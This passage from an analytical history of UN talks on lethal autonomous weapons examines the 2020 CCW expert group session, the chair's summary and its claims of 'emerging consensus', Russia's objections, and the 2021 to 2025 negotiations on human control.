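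After several hours of closed consultations, the chair announced that there was no consensus and proposed continuing informally, without the UN Web TV broadcast. That year, Human Rights Watch regretted that the Group's informal consultations had separated observers from the High Contracting Parties, and Ireland and Mexico called for full inclusivity between sessions.

On the last day, delegations argued about how the final report should describe the move to informal mode. Russia wanted it to record a decision by the High Contracting Parties, while most speakers regarded the move as a practical arrangement proposed by the chair. The adopted paragraph describes the chair's proposal as "not objected to and thus accepted" and adds that it does not set a precedent.

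The meeting adopted that report and set the Group's dates for 2025 even though it had never confirmed its rules. It could do so because Russia attended and did not block the text. In September 2020 the chair had a meeting room, an agenda and 56 participating states, but lacked Russia's acquiescence.

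## The chair's summary and what it could claim as agreed

The September 2020 session produced no report, and UNODA's table of the Group's reports has the entry "No report due to COVID-19" for that year. Delegates later received a Chairperson's Summary from Gjorgjinski dated 19 April 2021, almost seven months after the session closed. UNODA lists it as a 2020 working paper (CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.7) and only in English, whereas the agenda and programme of work are available in all six UN languages.

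In 2019 Gjorgjinski had attached his summary to an adopted report, so readers could compare the two and see what the Group had left out. In 2020 there was no report to attach it to. According to Reaching Critical Will's list of documents, the summary came six days after Russia's paper on the status of the 2020 meetings and a week before Pecsteen's first letter as the new chair. Gjorgjinski may have been replying to Russia, or he may just have wanted to finish before his successor started.

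The summary contains Gjorgjinski's personal observations, according to Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. He drew on the debate and on written submissions from before the session. Human Rights Watch counts 30 submissions but lists 31: 28 from individual states, one from nine states jointly, one from the Non-Aligned Movement and one from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The count probably leaves out the ICRC's. The list does not include a commentary that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had also sent.

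Russia is on the list. Its delegates stayed away in September, but Gjorgjinski had its written commentary, so the views he attributed to "delegations" could in principle have included Russia's.

### What the words for agreement could mean

Silence counts as assent when a chair asks the Group to adopt a text, but not in a debate, where nobody has asked for a decision. By Human Rights Watch's count, 46 of the 56 states that attended in 2020 spoke. The Arab Group or the Non-Aligned Movement may have spoken for some of the other ten. About 70 parties to the treaty, including Russia, took no part. Gjorgjinski's phrases about agreement therefore reflect only his impression of the debate and the papers.

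In paragraph 7 he reported a "widely held view" that international humanitarian law "requires human control, involvement or judgement" over weapons and the use of force. "Widely held" seems a fair description of the meeting, judging by Human Rights Watch's figures. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", as did the Arab Group. Thirty is about two-thirds of the states that spoke and just over half of those that attended, but less than a quarter of the treaty's 125 parties.

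However, Human Rights Watch counted states that used a term, whereas paragraph 7 is about what the law requires. France and Japan are both among the 30, yet in August 2021 they argued that the law contains no explicit requirement of human involvement, according to Bruun's chapter on that year, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. A government can favour human control as sound military practice, or as a good way to comply with the law, without believing that the law requires it. The US delegation made this distinction at the 2020 session itself. Its statement on the legal questions, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), argued that the law "does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such". On this view, the law requires that the use of a weapon respects the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants, on proportionality and on precautions.

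By adding "involvement or judgement" to paragraph 7, Gjorgjinski accommodated governments that avoided the word "control", including the United States, which had preferred "judgement" in 2019. Human Rights Watch writes that the vast majority of speakers recognised some role for humans. More than 30 states may therefore have been able to accept the sentence, though probably fewer than 30 believed that the law requires human control in particular.

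The count is even weaker evidence of support for a treaty. France, India, Japan and the Netherlands all used the term "human control", but Bruun lists all four among the states that, at the same session, opposed starting treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch argues that requiring meaningful human control in effect bans systems without it. That follows if a state wants the requirement to be binding, but these four had not asked for a binding instrument. At least 16 states referred to "meaningful human control", including some that mentioned it as a term others had embraced.

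Gjorgjinski made a bolder claim when he wrote of an "emerging consensus" that "fully autonomous weapon systems beyond human control" cannot comply with international humanitarian law. By calling the consensus "emerging", he was only predicting agreement, and any state could later prove him wrong by objecting.

He may have meant that he had heard nobody defend a weapon outside all human control. That would not be surprising, since few governments would want to defend one. Even Russia, in its September 2021 paper on the Group's report, said it was committed to human control over these weapons, however advanced. But it also wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, and it dismissed "meaningful human control" as generally irrelevant to the law and likely to politicise the discussion. If Russia had come to Geneva in 2020 and said the same, Human Rights Watch could have counted 31 states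 out of 47, and the Group would have been no closer to an agreed rule.

The US position also casts doubt on the claimed consensus. If the law does not require human control as such, a weapon beyond human control is unlawful only when its use breaks another rule. The United States might have accepted Gjorgjinski's sentence as a prediction about such weapons, but it had given a reason to reject it as a statement of law. Human Rights Watch notes that Gjorgjinski did not take a position on whether states should prohibit these systems. That made his sentence easier to accept. "Consensus" was still a poor choice of word, even qualified by "emerging", because his session had adopted nothing on the subject.

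He was more cautious about practical limits on weapons. "Several delegations", he wrote, considered it relevant that users could limit how long a system operates, its range, and which functions it performs autonomously. He probably understated the support for such limits. Minor had found them in at least 14 written commentaries. Bruun names Austria, Brazil, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United States and the Non-Aligned Movement among those that proposed measures of human control, including restrictions in time and space. A year later Russia also wrote that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make these weapons more predictable and so help users comply with the law.

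A reader who relied on the summary's labels could therefore misjudge which points had the most support. Russia and the United States could both largely support the point attributed to "several delegations", because it only called the limits relevant and did not oblige anyone to adopt them. The point described as an "emerging consensus" depended on the word "control", whose meaning states had disputed for years.

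Some sentences had no label. Human Rights Watch quotes one in which Gjorgjinski wrote that human operators "must have sufficient knowledge and understanding" of a weapon before they can trust it to do what they want in a given attack. Human Rights Watch found that at least 12 states, the ICRC and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research had stressed such understanding. That support was hardly enough to justify an unqualified "must". A reader who saw the sentence alone, under a UN document number, could easily take it for a rule that the Group had adopted.

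Outside observers sometimes used the word "agreed" more freely than the chair did. In a chapter on 2020, Bruun writes that the Group "agreed" that human control should guide a future framework. Bruun also reports agreement that human control is a means of complying with the law, that it depends on context, and that states should consider it throughout a weapon's life cycle. These may well be accurate descriptions of what delegates were saying, but none of them was a decision of the Group.

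### Russia's paper on the summary

Russia also submitted a paper that was probably about Gjorgjinski's summary. UNODA lists it as the tenth working paper of 2021 (CCW/GGE.1/2021/WP.10), under a title that begins "The position on the status of the summary of the Chairperson". The title gives no year, so it could refer to the summary Pecsteen issued in December 2021, but it closely follows the title of Russia's April paper on the status of the 2020 meetings. The paper's number is consistent with a date before December, since the next paper in the series has the title of a British contribution from June.

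The argument probably also followed from the April paper. If the September meeting had no official status, a summary of it could not be a record of the Group's work. In its September 2021 paper, the Russian Federation committed itself to the understandings in the Group's final reports for 2017, 2018 and 2019. That list fits the view that agreed language ended with the 2019 report, but it is weak evidence because there was no 2020 report to include.

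Russia's complaint would be weak as an objection to the summary's existence. States submit working papers without asking each other's permission, and Russia made its own complaint in a working paper. Gjorgjinski was also entitled to describe what he had heard and read, whatever the meeting's status. Russia had a better case against the phrase "emerging consensus", because any consensus in the Group required its consent and it had not been at the meeting to give or refuse it. Russia had sent the chair written commentary on the guiding principles, but this was not a response to the wording of his summary.

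No other title on UNODA's 2021 list concerns the status of the summary, so the official papers do not appear to include a formal defence of it. A July 2021 Human Rights Watch report, intended to inform the August session, repeatedly quotes the summary alongside states' own statements as evidence of convergence. It concludes that a majority of the treaty's parties agreed on the need for a new treaty. None of the passages it quotes from Gjorgjinski goes that far. Russia may have worried that a chair's impressions would be used in this way, as part of the case for negotiations.

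The summary seems to have had little influence on the 2021 talks. Bruun's account of that year cites the commonalities paper by Kārkliņš but not Gjorgjinski's summary. India, Turkey and the United States wanted any political declaration to be based on earlier consensus, such as the guiding principles, and a chair's summary could not provide that.

### Was the hybrid format the main obstacle?

The years before and after the hybrid session offer a rough test of whether remote participation was the main reason for the missing report. If it was, the Group should have done much better once everyone could return to Geneva.

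| Year | Format and official days | What the Group adopted | What the chair issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | In person, 7 days | A report with conclusions and the 11 guiding principles | A summary as an addendum to the report |
| 2020 | Hybrid, 5 days | No report | A summary as a working paper |
| 2021 | In person, 20 days | A short report without substantive recommendations | A summary as an annex to the report |

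In 2021 the Group had more meeting days than in any previous year, and Russia took part. To prepare, Pecsteen held online consultations on the written submissions before the first formal session, as Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapons show the imperative of prohibition* describes. He then combined states' proposals in a chair's paper, which he revised between August and December.

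The old disagreements came back almost unchanged. Most states wanted the recommendations to refer to "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those opposed, as Bruun reports. Under Pecsteen's paper, states would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that a rule based on levels of autonomy could work. India found the text on legal reviews of new weapons too prescriptive.

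Russia and the United States also argued that it was too early for the recommendations to mention the risk of bias. In 2019, a warning about social bias had disappeared from the draft report and reappeared in Gjorgjinski's addendum, although Acheson had heard nobody object to it. The later resistance makes it somewhat more plausible that a delegation had objected in private, but it does not show that one did.

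In December 2021 Pecsteen proposed that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration and give the Group a mandate to work towards an "instrument", without specifying whether it would be binding. He urged delegates to accept "constructive ambiguity", which had helped the Group agree on principle (c) two years earlier but failed this time. Austria, Brazil and others wanted the declaration to go beyond the guiding principles, while India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft already went too far. Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged. The Group agreed on only a few paragraphs, including one recording that it had considered various proposals without reaching consensus. It made no recommendation on its future mandate.

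The substantive parts of Pecsteen's draft then became a Chairperson's summary in an annex to the report. States had worked on this text for months as draft recommendations and then failed to adopt it, whereas Gjorgjinski wrote his summary from statements and submissions after a debate, and the Group had never negotiated it. Pecsteen's summary is the better guide to where the negotiations stood, but it is not agreed language.

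Over the three years, the format does not seem to have been the main obstacle. None of the disputes Bruun describes in 2021 depended on who attended in person and who joined by video. Just Security's *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons*, an article on the 2020 session, had already traced the deadlock to disagreement over whether existing law is mostly sufficient. In a joint statement in December 2021, sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and South Africa, blamed the way others had used the consensus rule and wrote that those who invoke a veto "should do so responsibly and seldom".

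The comparison has limits. The Group had a harder task in 2021 than in 2019, because it had to recommend what to do about the principles and what its next mandate should be. It also started its formal work late, having lost half of its planned 2020 meetings. More time might have produced a fuller report on weapon reviews or good practice, where delegations were closer to agreement, but a few more weeks seems less likely to have changed Russia's position on the mandate. The 2020 session is also a poor test of whether a hybrid meeting can adopt recommendations, because it closed with a second session still to come.

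Informal consultations produced a compromise mandate, which the Review Conference adopted. The mandate gave the Group ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus. Most delegations had wanted 15 or 20 days, and many had wanted a more ambitious task.

Later chairs also relied on informal meetings and on texts issued on their own authority. States appointed Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil by silence procedure in February 2022, and he held informal meetings on six days between April and June that year, according to the GGE on LAWS (2022). UNODA lists reports of the Group for 2022 and 2023. In November 2023 the High Contracting Parties gave the Group three more years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding what kind of instrument. *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* criticises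 that mandate as weak. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who gave the briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* as the Group's chair, used a "rolling text", a draft the chair revises as states comment. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes several versions of that text and his summary of the first 2025 session, again as a working paper. In September 2025, with one year of the mandate left, states were still suggesting changes to the first part of the rolling text.
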